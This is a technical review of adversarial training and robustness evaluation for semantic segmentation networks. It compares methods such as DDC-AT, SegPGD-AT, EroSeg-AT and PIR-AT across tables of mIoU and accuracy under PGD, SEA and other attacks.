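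4. The main and auxiliary branches learn the labels of their own pixels with cross-entropy. They share a backbone, the layers that extract features from the image.

This way the main branch doesn't have to fit a fragile pixel and its perturbed copy at the same time. As fragile pixels become stable, the mask branch returns them to the main branch. The developer discards the extra branches after training, so the finished model is no slower than an ordinary one.

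The table gives the mIoU, in per cent, of a PSPNet on PASCAL VOC, on clean images and under BIM attacks with two, four and six steps.

| Training | Clean | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.9 | 18.9 | 7.8 | 5.4 |
| Baseline adversarial training | 74.3 | 68.1 | 44.5 | 27.9 |
| DDC-AT | 76.0 | 75.6 | 47.9 | 33.8 |

DDC-AT beat the baseline by 1.7 points on clean images and by 5.9 points at six attack steps. But these are averages over only two training runs, and the standard deviations at six steps were 3.2 points for the baseline and 4.0 for DDC-AT, so some of the larger gain could be luck. Results on Cityscapes varied less. With PSPNet at six steps, DDC-AT led by 2.9 points, and neither method had a standard deviation above 1.0.

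The steep fall between two steps and six is a warning sign. By the end of training, the share of fragile pixels was almost zero, so the three-step training attack hardly changed any labels. Yet a four-step attack still cut mIoU from 76.0% to 47.9%. Some of this gap could be ordinary overfitting to the training images, but it also suggests that the model learned to resist one particular short attack rather than every attack within the budget.

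Xu and colleagues considered a six-step attack close to the worst case, because using 10 or 20 steps changed mIoU by no more than 2.5 points. The SEA attack later reduced a DDC-AT model's mIoU to almost zero.

### Replacing the inner attack

A cross-entropy attack with few steps is inefficient because much of its perturbation goes toward pixels the model already misclassifies. A loss designed for segmentation should therefore be especially useful in training, where each extra attack step adds a lot of computation. Gu and colleagues tested this by training some models on PGD perturbations and others on SegPGD perturbations, again leaving half of each batch clean.

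On Cityscapes, a PSPNet trained with three-step PGD kept an mIoU of 3.95% under a 100-step PGD attack, while one trained with three-step SegPGD kept 13.04%. With seven training steps, the figures were 22.8% and 23.13%, so the tuned loss made a big difference when the inner attack was very short and almost none when it was longer. Going from three to seven steps of plain PGD raised mIoU by nearly 19 points, about twice the gain from changing the loss at three steps, but it also nearly doubled the computation. These models were trained on half-clean batches, as in DDC-AT, and Halmosi and colleagues later identified this as a serious weakness.

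*RP-PGD* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) refined how SegPGD weights wrong pixels. SegPGD gives the same weight to pixels that were wrong from the start and pixels that the attack has flipped from correct to wrong. When Zhang and colleagues ran 100 steps of PGD on a PSPNet, fewer than 1% of the initially wrong pixels ever became correct, so an attacker can safely neglect them. Flipped pixels are more likely to flip back. Over a seven-step RP-PGD attack, the weight on pixels that have stayed correct falls from 0.93 to 0.50, while the weight on flipped pixels rises from 0 to 0.43 and the weight on initially wrong pixels stays at 0.07.

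RP-PGD also attacks the network's internal features. For each class, it averages the features of the pixels that are still classified correctly, then pushes these averages towards each other to make the classes harder to tell apart. The attack loss gives this term a weight of 0.25 and the pixel term a weight of 0.75. RP-PGD-AT trains the network on both clean and perturbed images.

The newest of these recipes comes from Song, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness*. They argue that a segmentation model uses the surroundings of a pixel to correct errors, which smooths out the effect of a perturbation. Their attack, EroSeg, therefore begins with correct pixels that the model is unsure about and spreads to more confident ones. The confidence limit starts at 0.8 and follows

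$$\tau_t = 1-(1-0.8)\,e^{-0.8t}$$

which gives 0.91 at step 1, 0.98 at step 3 and 0.999 at step 7. Pixels that belong to objects get a weight of 0.7, and background pixels get 0.3. In EroSeg-AT, the learner minimises the cross-entropy on clean images plus a weighted cross-entropy on the perturbed ones.

The rising limit probably matters less than it seems to. Cross-entropy already gives confident, correct pixels little influence (about 0.02 on the scale used earlier for a pixel with 0.98 confidence), so leaving them out makes little difference unless there are a great many. After the first few steps, EroSeg is close to the masked cross-entropy with extra weight on objects.

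### Five inner attacks compared

Song and colleagues trained DeepLabv3 and PSPNet models on two datasets with five inner attacks, using either three or seven attack steps. The table shows mIoU (%) under a 20-step PGD attack for the models trained with seven steps.

| Inner attack in training | DeepLabv3, VOC | DeepLabv3, Cityscapes | PSPNet, VOC | PSPNet, Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 | 1.5 | 6.2 | 2.8 |
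| PGD | 25.1 | 21.9 | 18.0 | 20.7 |
| SegPGD | 24.6 | 20.0 | 17.1 | 16.0 |
| CosPGD | 25.1 | 23.4 | 19.0 | 20.8 |
| RP-PGD | 26.0 | 24.6 | 20.1 | 20.9 |
| EroSeg | 26.6 | 25.4 | 21.9 | 21.4 |

Training with any of these attacks is far better than training with none, but the differences between them are small. Across eight combinations of model, dataset and number of steps, EroSeg training beat PGD training by an average of 2.2 points under this test, and RP-PGD training beat it by 1.3. Raising the number of steps in PGD training from three to seven added 4.0 points. SegPGD training was worse than PGD training in seven of the eight cases, the opposite of what Gu and colleagues found when they introduced SegPGD. Song and colleagues used their own versions of the rival methods and tested them with far fewer steps than Gu and colleagues did, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

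Song and colleagues present EroSeg's overall advantage as larger than this. For seven-step training, they report that EroSeg averages 34.00% mIoU across all their attacks, against 31.53% for "existing methods". The 31.53% matches the mean of the four rival attacks, including the weakest. EroSeg leads the best of the four, RP-PGD, by 1.3 points, since RP-PGD averages 32.7%.

The table also gives no standard deviations. Since DDC-AT models varied by up to 4 points between two runs under a similar test, a lead of one or two points for a single model is weak evidence of a real difference. But EroSeg came first in every comparison, which would be unlikely if the differences were due only to chance.

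Part of EroSeg's advantage comes from better performance without any attack. On PASCAL VOC, the DeepLabv3 trained with seven-step EroSeg had a clean mIoU of 71.5%, compared with 65.8% for PGD. Under the 20-step attack, the EroSeg model kept 37% of its clean score and the PGD model kept 38%, so the EroSeg model still scored higher but lost a slightly larger share of its performance. On Cityscapes, the same architecture kept 50% of its clean score with EroSeg and 47% with PGD, which looks like a real gain in robustness.

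The tests were weak, consisting of PGD with 10 and 20 steps and the older CW attack. The EroSeg-trained DeepLabv3 on PASCAL VOC fell from 39.9% at 10 steps to 26.6% at 20, so there is no reason to think 20 steps found the worst perturbation. Song and colleagues also list a hyperparameter $\alpha$ of 0.001 without defining it. If it is the step size on a scale from 0 to 1, 20 steps can change a pixel value by at most 0.02, or 5.1/255, so an attack that starts from the clean image never reaches the budget of 8/255.

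A bigger limitation is that none of the test attacks used a loss designed for segmentation. The comparison can show whether training on a tuned attack helps against plain PGD, but not whether it helps against another tuned attack. *FSPGD* (2025) is better suited to that question because it tests models trained on one attack's perturbations against attacks not used in their training.

### Training with the attack losses

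Croce and colleagues also tried their attack losses in adversarial training, but got no improvement over cross-entropy. They say this is unsurprising, because the properties that make the Jensen-Shannon divergence good for attacking a model are harmful when training one. Its gradient nearly vanishes at the pixels the model misclassifies most confidently, which are the ones that most need correcting during training.

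This is a good reason not to train the model on an attack loss. It doesn't explain why using such a loss only in the inner attack, while still training the model on cross-entropy, would fail to help. Croce and colleagues don't say which of these they tried and give no figures, so their null result is weaker evidence against tuned inner attacks than it first appears.

EroSeg-AT uses a masked and weighted loss to generate attacks and cross-entropy to train the model. Danskin's theorem doesn't justify this combination, but the resulting models were no less robust than those trained with one shared loss. The theoretical objection therefore seems to matter little in practice, at least under the short attacks that Song and colleagues used.

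### Starting from a robust classifier

Croce and colleagues did adopt PIR-AT (pre-trained ImageNet robust adversarial training), which changes the weights that training starts from. Developers normally take the backbone of a segmentation model from a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They then add a decoder, the part that turns features into a label for each pixel, with random weights. PIR-AT also starts the decoder from random weights, but it takes the backbone from a classifier that has already gone through adversarial training.

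The rest of the recipe is fairly standard:

1. For each batch, run two or five PGD steps that raise the cross-entropy, with a budget of 4/255 and a step size of 0.01.
2. Update the whole network on the perturbed images only, again with cross-entropy.
3. Treat background as a class of its own, because a real attacker can change background pixels too.

The ordinary version of the ConvNeXt-T backbone, a convolutional network from 2022, correctly classifies 80.9% of clean ImageNet photographs but none under attack at 4/255. The robust version correctly classifies 72.7% of clean photographs and 49.5% under attack.

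Croce and colleagues varied the backbone and the numbers of attack steps and epochs (passes over the training data), keeping the rest of the set-up fixed. The table shows results for UPerNet, a segmentation architecture, with a ConvNeXt-T backbone on PASCAL VOC. Each cell gives pixel accuracy, then mIoU, in per cent, with SEA as the attack. The table also gives the estimated computation relative to 50 epochs of ordinary training.

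| Backbone | Steps | Epochs | Cost | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 | 50 | 3 | 93.4 / 77.4 | 2.6 / 0.1 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Robust | 2 | 50 | 3 | 92.9 / 75.9 | 86.7 / 60.8 | 50.2 / 21.0 |
| Ordinary | 2 | 300 | 18 | 93.1 / 76.3 | 86.5 / 59.6 | 44.1 / 16.6 |
| Ordinary | 5 | 50 | 6 | 91.9 / 73.1 | 86.7 / 59.0 | 65.3 / 28.2 |
| Robust | 5 | 50 | 6 | 92.7 / 75.2 | 88.6 / 64.9 | 71.7 / 34.6 |
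| Ordinary | 5 | 300 | 36 | 92.8 / 75.5 | 88.6 / 64.8 | 71.5 / 35.1 |

With two steps and 50 epochs, accuracy at 4/255 was 2.6% when training started from the ordinary backbone and 86.7% when it started from the robust one. This is by far the largest effect these studies report for a single change to the training recipe. The model that failed was also the best of the six on clean images, so testing on clean images alone would not have revealed the problem.

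An ordinary backbone needed 300 epochs to match or come close to the results the robust backbone reached after 50, with either two or five steps. At 8/255 with two steps, its mIoU was still 4.4 points lower.

Training with more attack steps helped most at 8/255, twice the training budget. With the robust backbone, going from two steps to five raised mIoU from 60.8% to 64.9% at 4/255 and from 21.0% to 34.6% at 8/255. Tuning the inner attack added 2.2 points on average in Song and colleagues' tests, but the two studies used different models and attacks, so the comparison is only a rough guide to what matters most.

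The saving in training time depends on someone else having already trained the robust classifier. Croce and colleagues started one of their models from a classifier trained for 50 epochs on ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million images. That is about as many images as 7,500 epochs on their 8,498 PASCAL VOC training images, although the ImageNet images were smaller. Developers can download such classifiers for free, so they do save this time. A developer who needs an architecture with no existing robust classifier would have to train one first.

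### Harder data and other architectures

ADE20K is a more demanding dataset of everyday scenes, with 151 classes including background. Croce and colleagues believed their models were the first robust ones for this dataset. The table has the same format as the previous one, and the models have the same architecture.

| Backbone | Steps | Epochs | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 | 128 | 73.4 / 36.4 | 0.4 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
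| Robust | 2 | 128 | 72.0 / 34.7 | 45.9 / 15.1 | 5.9 / 1.9 |
| Ordinary | 5 | 128 | 68.0 / 26.1 | 52.2 / 12.8 | 24.6 / 3.3 |
| Robust | 5 | 32 | 68.8 / 25.2 | 56.2 / 13.7 | 30.6 / 5.0 |
| Robust | 5 | 128 | 70.5 / 31.7 | 55.5 / 17.2 | 26.4 / 4.9 |

Two-step training from an ordinary backbone also failed on ADE20K, and a shortage of training images can't be the reason. The dataset has about 20,000 training images, so the model saw some 2.6 million perturbed images in 128 epochs. That is about as many as in 300 epochs on PASCAL VOC, where the same recipe produced a robust model. Croce and colleagues contrast the failures on PASCAL VOC with ImageNet classification, where 50 epochs of two-step training are enough. They suspect that adversarial training is harder for segmentation because the inner attack is a harder problem to solve.

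With five steps and a robust backbone, the model kept 55.5% accuracy at 4/255 but only 17.2% mIoU. Accuracy fell by about a fifth from its clean value, and mIoU by almost half. The imbalance was milder on PASCAL VOC, where mIoU fell from 75.2% to 64.9% and accuracy fell by 4.1 points. Cross-entropy gives every pixel equal weight, so it does little to protect small classes.

The length of training also affected the two metrics differently. After 32 epochs, the robust backbone already gave better results under attack than the ordinary one did after 128, with a quarter of the training. Continuing to 128 epochs raised mIoU at 4/255, the attack budget used in training, from 13.7% to 17.2%, but lowered accuracy from 56.2% to 55.5%. At 8/255, accuracy fell by 4.2 points and mIoU stayed about the same.

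Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on clean images more on ADE20K than on PASCAL VOC. An ordinary UPerNet scores 41.1% mIoU on clean ADE20K images, over nine points more than the best five-step model. The difference on PASCAL VOC is about two points.

Starting from a robust backbone helped not only convolutional models but also Segmenter, a transformer-based model with less than half as many parameters. On ADE20K at 4/255, Segmenter reached 14.9% mIoU when it started from a robust backbone and 11.1% when it started from an ordinary one.

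The architecture makes a large difference. On PASCAL VOC at 4/255, a PSPNet trained with PIR-AT reached 47.7% mIoU, while the UPerNet reached 64.9%. Some of the gap is probably due to the PSPNet's ResNet-50 backbone, which came from a less robust classifier (35.0% accuracy on ImageNet at 4/255, compared with 49.5% for ConvNeXt-T). A larger ConvNeXt raised the UPerNet's mIoU by only 1.1 points.

PIR-AT is hard to rank against SegPGD-AT because the published results differ in architecture or attack strength. Croce and colleagues point out that their PIR-AT UPerNet kept 34.6% mIoU at 8/255, twice the 17.0% that Gu and colleagues reported for SegPGD-AT, despite training at half that budget. But the SegPGD-AT model was a PSPNet. The PIR-AT PSPNet kept 11.2% at 8/255, though it faced a much stronger test than the 100 steps of SegPGD used for the 17.0% result. Croce and colleagues couldn't run SEA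 on the SegPGD-AT model because it wasn't public, so the comparison doesn't show which recipe is better for a PSPNet.

The research has also been slow to move to newer architectures. The 2026 EroSeg study still uses PSPNet and DeepLabv3, which both date from 2017. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), a benchmark of segmentation and detection models, collects published results for adversarially trained versions of PSPNet and UPerNet. It says the training improves reliability "to some extent" but describes the remaining gap as significant.

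All five recipes train against small changes to every pixel, which may not help much against other kinds of attack. *SegPAR* (2026) describes a sparse black-box attack, which changes only a small number of pixels. Its tests included DDC-AT models and models trained with Xu and colleagues' baseline. Adversarial training gave meaningful protection mainly on Cityscapes' high-resolution images, and lower-resolution images remained vulnerable. The paper's tentative explanation is that a sparse attack has more places to search in a larger image. If so, some of the protection on Cityscapes comes from image size rather than anything the models learned.

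## How much of that robustness survives stronger attacks and other metrics?

Most methods for hardening segmentation models were tested in the papers that proposed them, often with short attacks that used plain cross-entropy. Halmosi and colleagues suspected that the reported robustness was too high, because the published DDC-AT and SegPGD-AT models did about as well on clean images as ordinary models, while robust image classifiers usually do worse. They checked by running ten attacks on 22 hardened models at a budget of 8/255.

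Models trained on half-clean batches turned out to have almost no robustness. The PIR-AT models did much better, and their accuracy and standard mIoU have changed little in later tests. It is less clear whether they are robust on small objects.

### Ten attacks and three scores

For each image, Halmosi and colleagues counted only the most damaging of ten attacks. Four of these come from a version of SEA with four losses: the Jensen-Shannon divergence, masked cross-entropy, SegPGD's weighted cross-entropy and a masked loss on rescaled scores.

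They designed two more themselves, PAdam-CE and PAdam-Cos. Both take 200 steps with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each pixel value, and return to within the budget after every step. PAdam-CE raises the cross-entropy. PAdam-Cos lowers the cosine similarity between the model's raw scores $u$ for the whole image and the true labels, written as 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere. For $n$ pixels, that similarity is

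$$\cos = \frac{\sum_{a} u_{a y_a}}{\sqrt{n}\,\|u\|_2}$$

Multiplying all of the model's scores by 10 changes neither the value PAdam-Cos optimizes nor its gradient. Inflated scores therefore don't affect PAdam-Cos, though they can make Houdini's gradient vanish.

The other four attacks have no fixed limit on perturbation size. Rony, Pesquet and Ben Ayed's ALMAProx looks for the smallest perturbation that makes 99% of pixels wrong. It turns that requirement into a penalty and makes the perturbation as small as the penalty allows. PDPGD works similarly, and the last two attacks are DAG with different step sizes. Halmosi and colleagues scaled down any perturbation that exceeded 8/255.

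They scored the models on pixel accuracy and two versions of mIoU. Class-wise mIoU, the usual version, pools the pixel counts over all $N$ images before dividing:

$$\text{class-wise mIoU} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K}\frac{\sum_{i} TP_{ci}}{\sum_{i}\left(TP_{ci}+FP_{ci}+FN_{ci}\right)}$$

Image-wise mIoU divides within each image and then averages:

$$\text{image-wise mIoU} = \frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{c=1}^{K}\frac{TP_{ci}}{TP_{ci}+FP_{ci}+FN_{ci}}$$

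Suppose one photograph contains a bird of 10,000 pixels and another a bird of 100 pixels. A model finds 9,000 pixels of the large bird, misses the small one completely and makes no other mistakes. The class-wise IoU for birds is $9{,}000/10{,}100$, or 0.89. The image-wise average is 0.45, because the small bird counts as much as the large one.

### Half-clean batches

The table shows the results for PSPNet. Each cell gives pixel accuracy, then class-wise mIoU, in per cent.

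| Training | Share of perturbed images | Cityscapes, clean | Cityscapes, attacked | PASCAL VOC, clean | PASCAL VOC, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 93.1 / 66.3 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 91.9 / 68.9 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| DDC-AT | Half | 92.8 / 63.9 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 91.4 / 67.5 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| PGD | Half | 92.5 / 61.9 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 91.2 / 66.7 | 0.5 / 0.1 |
| SegPGD | Half | 91.8 / 59.7 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 88.2 / 51.6 | 0.2 / 0.0 |
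| PGD | All | 83.8 / 32.7 | 51.5 / 16.4 | 79.3 / 24.3 | 39.3 / 5.4 |
| SegPGD | All | 83.3 / 31.2 | 69.8 / 20.3 | 79.1 / 23.3 | 46.2 / 5.9 |

Every model trained on half clean images fell to about zero, and the DeepLabv3 versions did no better. Xu and colleagues had reported 33.8% mIoU for the DDC-AT PSPNet on PASCAL VOC under a six-step attack with nearly the same perturbation budget.

Croce and colleagues had already found this weakness at 2/255, a quarter of the budget. SEA left the DDC-AT model with 0.2% accuracy and 0.1% mIoU, while SegPGD and CosPGD left it with 3.9% and 7.1% accuracy.

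DDC-AT gives some protection, but only against extremely small changes. Under TsallisPGD, Matyasko and colleagues' DDC-AT model for Cityscapes kept 62.9% accuracy at 0.25/255, where an ordinary model kept 7.2%. At 1/255, the smallest change an 8-bit image can store, it kept only 4.1%. Halmosi and colleagues likewise found with their minimum-perturbation attacks that DDC-AT and SegPGD-AT models broke at around 0.5/255 and ordinary ones at around 0.25/255, a difference they call "practically insignificant".

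A different choice of attack could have led to the opposite conclusion. On Cityscapes, DAG with the smaller step cut the image-wise mIoU of an ordinary DeepLabv3 from 51.2% to 5.5%, but it cut the DDC-AT version's mIoU only from 49.6% to 45.3%. PAdam-Cos cut the DDC-AT version's mIoU to 0.6%. DAG probably failed against DDC-AT because it ignores the perturbation budget. With a step of 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, its 200 steps can add up to 51/255, and scaling that down to 8/255 leaves less than a sixth of the perturbation.

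Testing with even the strongest single attack can overstate a model's robustness. For a PSPNet trained on PASCAL VOC with batches of half clean and half PGD-attacked images, the strongest single attack left 2.8% accuracy, while choosing the most damaging attack for each image left 0.5%.

Halmosi and colleagues conclude that the share of perturbed images is the most decisive factor in training. The SegPGD models are the clearest evidence, because the same team trained both versions and changed only that share. On Cityscapes, accuracy under attack rose from 0.0% to 69.8%.

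The share of clean images can't be the whole explanation, though. Croce and colleagues trained only on perturbed images, and their two-step recipe still failed when it started from an ordinary backbone. When half of a batch is clean, half of the loss still penalises mistakes on perturbed images, so mixing alone shouldn't remove all robustness. A plausible explanation is that the models learned to resist one short attack and the clean images made this easier.

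The study also doesn't cover every published half-clean model. Gu and colleagues never released theirs, so Halmosi and colleagues trained replacements with their code. The replacements used the same configuration as the PGD models, which implies three attack steps. Gu and colleagues' strongest models used seven, so they may be more robust than the replacements.

### Does a tuned inner attack help after all?

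With fully perturbed batches, SegPGD training beat PGD training on all three scores under attack in all four combinations of architecture and dataset. The largest gains were on Cityscapes, where PSPNet gained 18.4 points of accuracy under attack and 3.9 points of class-wise mIoU, and DeepLabv3 gained 20.4 and 5.0 points. On PASCAL VOC, neither architecture gained more than 0.6 points of mIoU.

The comparison seems fair from the paper's description, because the inner attacks apparently took the same number of steps. In a three-step SegPGD attack, a misclassified pixel has zero weight at the first step, a fifth of a correctly classified pixel's weight at the second and half of it at the third. The attack therefore concentrates on correctly classified pixels throughout. But the comparison used only one model per setting, so it doesn't show how much the results would vary between training runs.

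Halmosi and colleagues also tested models with attacks that used several different losses, which can show whether training on one loss protects against another. Song and colleagues did not do this in their comparison of five inner attacks. The table gives the image-wise mIoU of the two fully perturbed DeepLabv3 models on Cityscapes.

| Test attack | PGD training | SegPGD training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
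| None | 33.4 | 32.7 | −0.7 |
| Cross-entropy (PAdam-CE) | 20.7 | 23.1 | 2.5 |
| Cosine similarity (PAdam-Cos) | 22.6 | 25.4 | 2.8 |
| SegPGD's weighted cross-entropy | 17.7 | 25.5 | 7.7 |
| Masked cross-entropy | 18.1 | 26.2 | 8.1 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 17.2 | 25.1 | 8.0 |
| Worst of all ten, per image | 15.9 | 21.8 | 6.0 |

SegPGD training used only one of the three losses that put less weight on misclassified pixels, but it added about 8 points against each of them, so the robustness carried over to the masked and Jensen-Shannon losses. The gain against plain cross-entropy was only 2.5 points, and cross-entropy became the most damaging single attack on the SegPGD-trained model. The attacks differ in their optimisers as well as their losses, so comparing models under the same attack is safer than comparing attacks on the same model.

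This may partly explain why Song and colleagues found no benefit from SegPGD training, because their tests could not show the larger gains against tuned losses. But it doesn't explain why SegPGD training did worse in their tests rather than slightly better.

Croce and colleagues' null result with their own attack losses doesn't directly contradict this. They did not report trying SegPGD's loss, and their robust backbone and longer inner attack may have left less to gain. Gu and colleagues' gains had also nearly vanished when training used seven attack steps. These results suggest that a tuned loss mainly makes up for an inner attack that is too short.

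*On Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models* (2023) describes another inner attack, which lowers the cosine similarity of the model's internal features instead of targeting its output. The paper reports "nontrivial robustness" for networks trained with this attack or with cross-entropy, but measures that robustness with its own evaluation framework.

The SegPGD models are still far from usable. Cityscapes has 19 classes, so a model that segmented four of them perfectly and missed the rest would have an mIoU of 21%, slightly more than the 20.3% that the PSPNet kept. On PASCAL VOC, about 74% of pixels are background, so a model that labelled every pixel as background would have about 74% accuracy and 3.5% mIoU under any attack. The SegPGD-trained PSPNet kept 46.2% accuracy and 5.9% mIoU.

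### Do robust models sacrifice small objects?

PIR-AT produced the study's best models, called SEA-AT. SEA-AT-Tiny, which has the smaller backbone, kept 71.8% accuracy on PASCAL VOC under all ten attacks. Its class-wise mIoU fell from 72.1% to 32.8%, and its image-wise mIoU fell further, from 74.1% to 13.2%. The version with a larger backbone showed a similar gap, with 32.7% class-wise and 12.9% image-wise mIoU under attack. By contrast, every other model that kept any robustness had a higher image-wise than class-wise mIoU.

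Halmosi and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards large objects. They think PIR-AT models learn to protect the largest objects at the expense of small ones, which hardly affect accuracy or class-wise mIoU. In their two example photographs of birds, the attacks erased the small birds completely but left much of the large one.

That reading depends on how image-wise mIoU treats classes absent from an image. If a class is neither present nor predicted, its IoU is $0/0$, and the paper doesn't specify a value for this case. If such classes counted as zero, an image with background and two object classes could score at most $3/21$, or 14%. If they counted as one, almost every clean image would score above 90%. A clean score of 74.1% therefore suggests that the calculation skips them.

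Because the image-wise score skips only classes absent from both the prediction and the ground truth, a few stray pixels can lower it sharply. Suppose a model segments a photograph with an IoU of 0.93 for the background and 0.70 for a bird, so the image scores 0.82. If an attack adds a few pixels of four other classes, each of those classes now counts, with an IoU of zero. The score drops to $1.63/6$, or 0.27, although the bird's segmentation has barely changed. A low image-wise score therefore doesn't prove that small objects have disappeared.

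The supplement to the study contains a more serious puzzle. Its weakest attack on SEA-AT-Tiny, apparently one of the DAG runs, did almost nothing by the usual measures. (The supplementary tables seem to attach the wrong names to some attacks, since the same numbers appear beside other names in the main paper.)

| SEA-AT-Tiny on PASCAL VOC | Accuracy | Class-wise mIoU | Image-wise mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|
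| Clean | 92.8 | 72.1 | 74.1 |
| Weakest attack | 92.4 | 69.1 | 20.0 |
| Worst of all ten, per image | 71.8 | 32.8 | 13.2 |

Missing objects can't explain the drop from 74.1% to 20.0%. In an image with a well-segmented background and one object, erasing the object completely would still leave a score of about 47%. Stray pixels could explain the drop only if this very weak attack added about six wrong classes to a typical image.

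Nothing similar happened to the PSPNet trained on half-clean PGD batches. A weak attack lowered its accuracy much more, from 91.2% to 72.6%, yet its image-wise mIoU fell only from 68.5% to 41.6%. The ordinary version of SEA-AT-Tiny does show the same reversal as the hardened one, keeping 17.0% class-wise mIoU and 9.3% image-wise under one weak attack. Adversarial training can't have caused that gap, because this version never trained on perturbed images.

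The most likely explanation is that the clean and attacked image-wise scores for this architecture are on different scales, though only the evaluation code could confirm it. If so, 20.0% is close to what the model would score without an attack, and the 13.2% under all ten attacks is about two thirds of that. Class-wise mIoU fell to less than half of its clean value. PIR-AT models would then lose a smaller share of their image-wise score than of their class-wise score, and most of the statistical evidence that small objects are neglected would disappear.

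There is firmer evidence that PIR-AT protects objects less well than background. On object pixels alone, SEA-AT-Tiny's accuracy fell from 86.4% to 53.0%, a loss of 33 points, compared with 21 points over all pixels. The fully perturbed PSPNet models did worse, and with SegPGD training, accuracy on object pixels was only 38.5% on clean images and 9.1% under attack. But these figures don't separate small objects from large ones. A direct test would group objects by size and measure how many in each group an attack erases.

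The budget matters too, because Croce and colleagues trained the PIR-AT models at 4/255 and Halmosi and colleagues attacked them at 8/255. Halmosi and colleagues give 8/255 as the training budget, which is correct for the models they trained themselves but not for the two PIR-AT models. Their verdict of "a very low level of robustness" therefore applies to perturbations twice as large as those used to train PIR-AT. At 4/255, the model with the smaller backbone keeps most of its accuracy and class-wise mIoU, but the study doesn't report image-wise scores at that budget.

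### Have PIR-AT's results held up?

Three teams have now attacked the PIR-AT model with the smaller backbone on PASCAL VOC. Each cell gives accuracy, then class-wise mIoU.

| Test | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEA, the original evaluation | 88.6 / 64.9 | 71.7 / 34.6 | 28.1 / 5.5 |
| Ten attacks, worst per image | not tested | 71.8 / 32.8 | not tested |
| TsallisPGD, one run | 88.7 / 64.7 | 72.8 / 39.0 | 30.7 / 9.7 |
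| Best combination of fixed Tsallis losses | 88.6 / 64.4 | 71.2 / 36.3 | 27.2 / 7.3 |

At 8/255, accuracy was between 71.2% and 71.8% and mIoU between 32.8% and 36.3% across the three combined tests, whereas DDC-AT's published score disappeared under stronger attacks. The robustness of the PIR-AT Segmenter on ADE20K has also held up. At 8/255, it kept 33.3% accuracy and 5.4% mIoU under SEA, and 32.9% accuracy and 6.5% mIoU under Matyasko and colleagues' best combination.

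The Tsallis combination lowers accuracy slightly more than SEA does but lowers mIoU less at the two larger budgets, probably because only SEA includes a loss with class weights. Combining both methods could probably lower mIoU a little further.

Small differences between the tests' results mean little because the teams prepared the images differently. Croce and colleagues attacked a central 473-by-473-pixel crop, while Halmosi and colleagues attacked whole photographs. The same model's clean mIoU was 75.2% in the original evaluation and 72.1% in the re-evaluation. The model kept 46% of the corresponding clean score under SEA and 45% under the ten attacks.

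The tests also have much in common. Halmosi and colleagues' set includes SEA's attacks, which did the most damage on most images for this model. The Tsallis combination uses SEA's optimiser, its shrinking budget and its way of choosing an attack for each image. The tests' agreement is good evidence that changing the loss reveals little further weakness, but weaker evidence about attacks that work differently. More computation doesn't seem to help much either, since Croce and colleagues found that raising SEA's runs from 300 to 500 steps gained too little to justify the extra computation.

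Robustness that survives stronger attacks can still be modest. At 8/255, the model's 71.7% accuracy is below the 74% that a model would get by labelling everything as background, although its mIoU is about ten times higher than that baseline's.

### The cost on clean images

Halmosi and colleagues see their results as confirming the trade-off between clean performance and robustness. The half-clean models did well on clean images but had no robustness. The fully perturbed models gained some robustness but lost much of their clean performance. On PASCAL VOC, a PSPNet's clean mIoU was 68.9% with ordinary training and 23.3% with fully perturbed SegPGD training.

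But a loss that large isn't inevitable. Croce and colleagues used PIR-AT to train a PSPNet with the same ResNet-50 design on the same dataset. It had a clean mIoU of 68.9% and kept 50.6% accuracy and 11.2% mIoU under attacks at 8/255. The SegPGD model kept 46.2% and 5.9%, so the PIR-AT model was better on both clean and attacked images. PIR-AT used a robust starting point, more attack steps and half the training budget, and any of these could account for the difference. The two evaluations also used different image preparation, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 45 points in clean mIoU.

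Robustness still comes with some loss of accuracy on clean images. In Croce and colleagues' evaluation, the DDC-AT PSPNet had a clean mIoU of 75.9%, seven points above the PIR-AT version, but no robustness. With the UPerNet architecture, the loss almost disappears on PASCAL VOC. In Halmosi and colleagues' tests, the version with the smaller backbone had a clean mIoU of 72.5% with ordinary training and 72.1% with PIR-AT. They argue that this apparent lack of a trade-off hides a poor image-wise score under attack. That argument is weaker if the image-wise scores are on different scales, but the model still loses more than half of its class-wise mIoU at 8/255. Accuracy on clean images also drops clearly on the harder ADE20K dataset.

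### The missing black-box test

All of these attacks follow the model's gradients. Some defences survive such attacks only because their gradients are misleading or close to zero, a problem called gradient masking. AutoAttack, the standard test for image classifiers, includes a black-box attack partly to catch this problem. SEA has no equivalent. Croce and colleagues considered designing an efficient black-box attack on segmentation models a separate research problem and left it to future work. They acknowledge that SEA may overestimate the robustness of a defence that masks its gradients. Halmosi and colleagues also used only white-box attacks.

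A transfer attack would be a simple way to check the reported robustness. An evaluator would create perturbations on another model, such as an ordinary UPerNet or a hardened Segmenter, and apply them to the PIR-AT model. Normally they should do less damage than a direct attack. If they did more, the direct attack must have missed stronger perturbations within the budget, and that robustness figure would be too high.

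Gradient masking is unlikely to explain PIR-AT's results. Adversarially trained models rarely have this problem, and the PASCAL VOC model's accuracy keeps falling as the attack budget grows, as it should if the gradients are informative. The risk is greater for defences that clean up an image before an ordinary model segments it. Croce and colleagues mention two of these, one using an autoencoder and one using Wiener filters. Their designers tested them only against limited attacks, and stronger attacks have broken similar defences for image classifiers.

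## Can pose estimators be hardened in the same way?

Pose estimators might be hardened in the same way, but no published study appears to have run the decisive test, which is to train a body-pose model adversarially and then attack it with a loss tuned to PCKh or a similar metric. The closest evidence comes from a landmark detector for X-rays, which held up well under ordinary PGD. Most research on pose has gone into attacks on undefended models, which gives some idea of what a defence would have to withstand.

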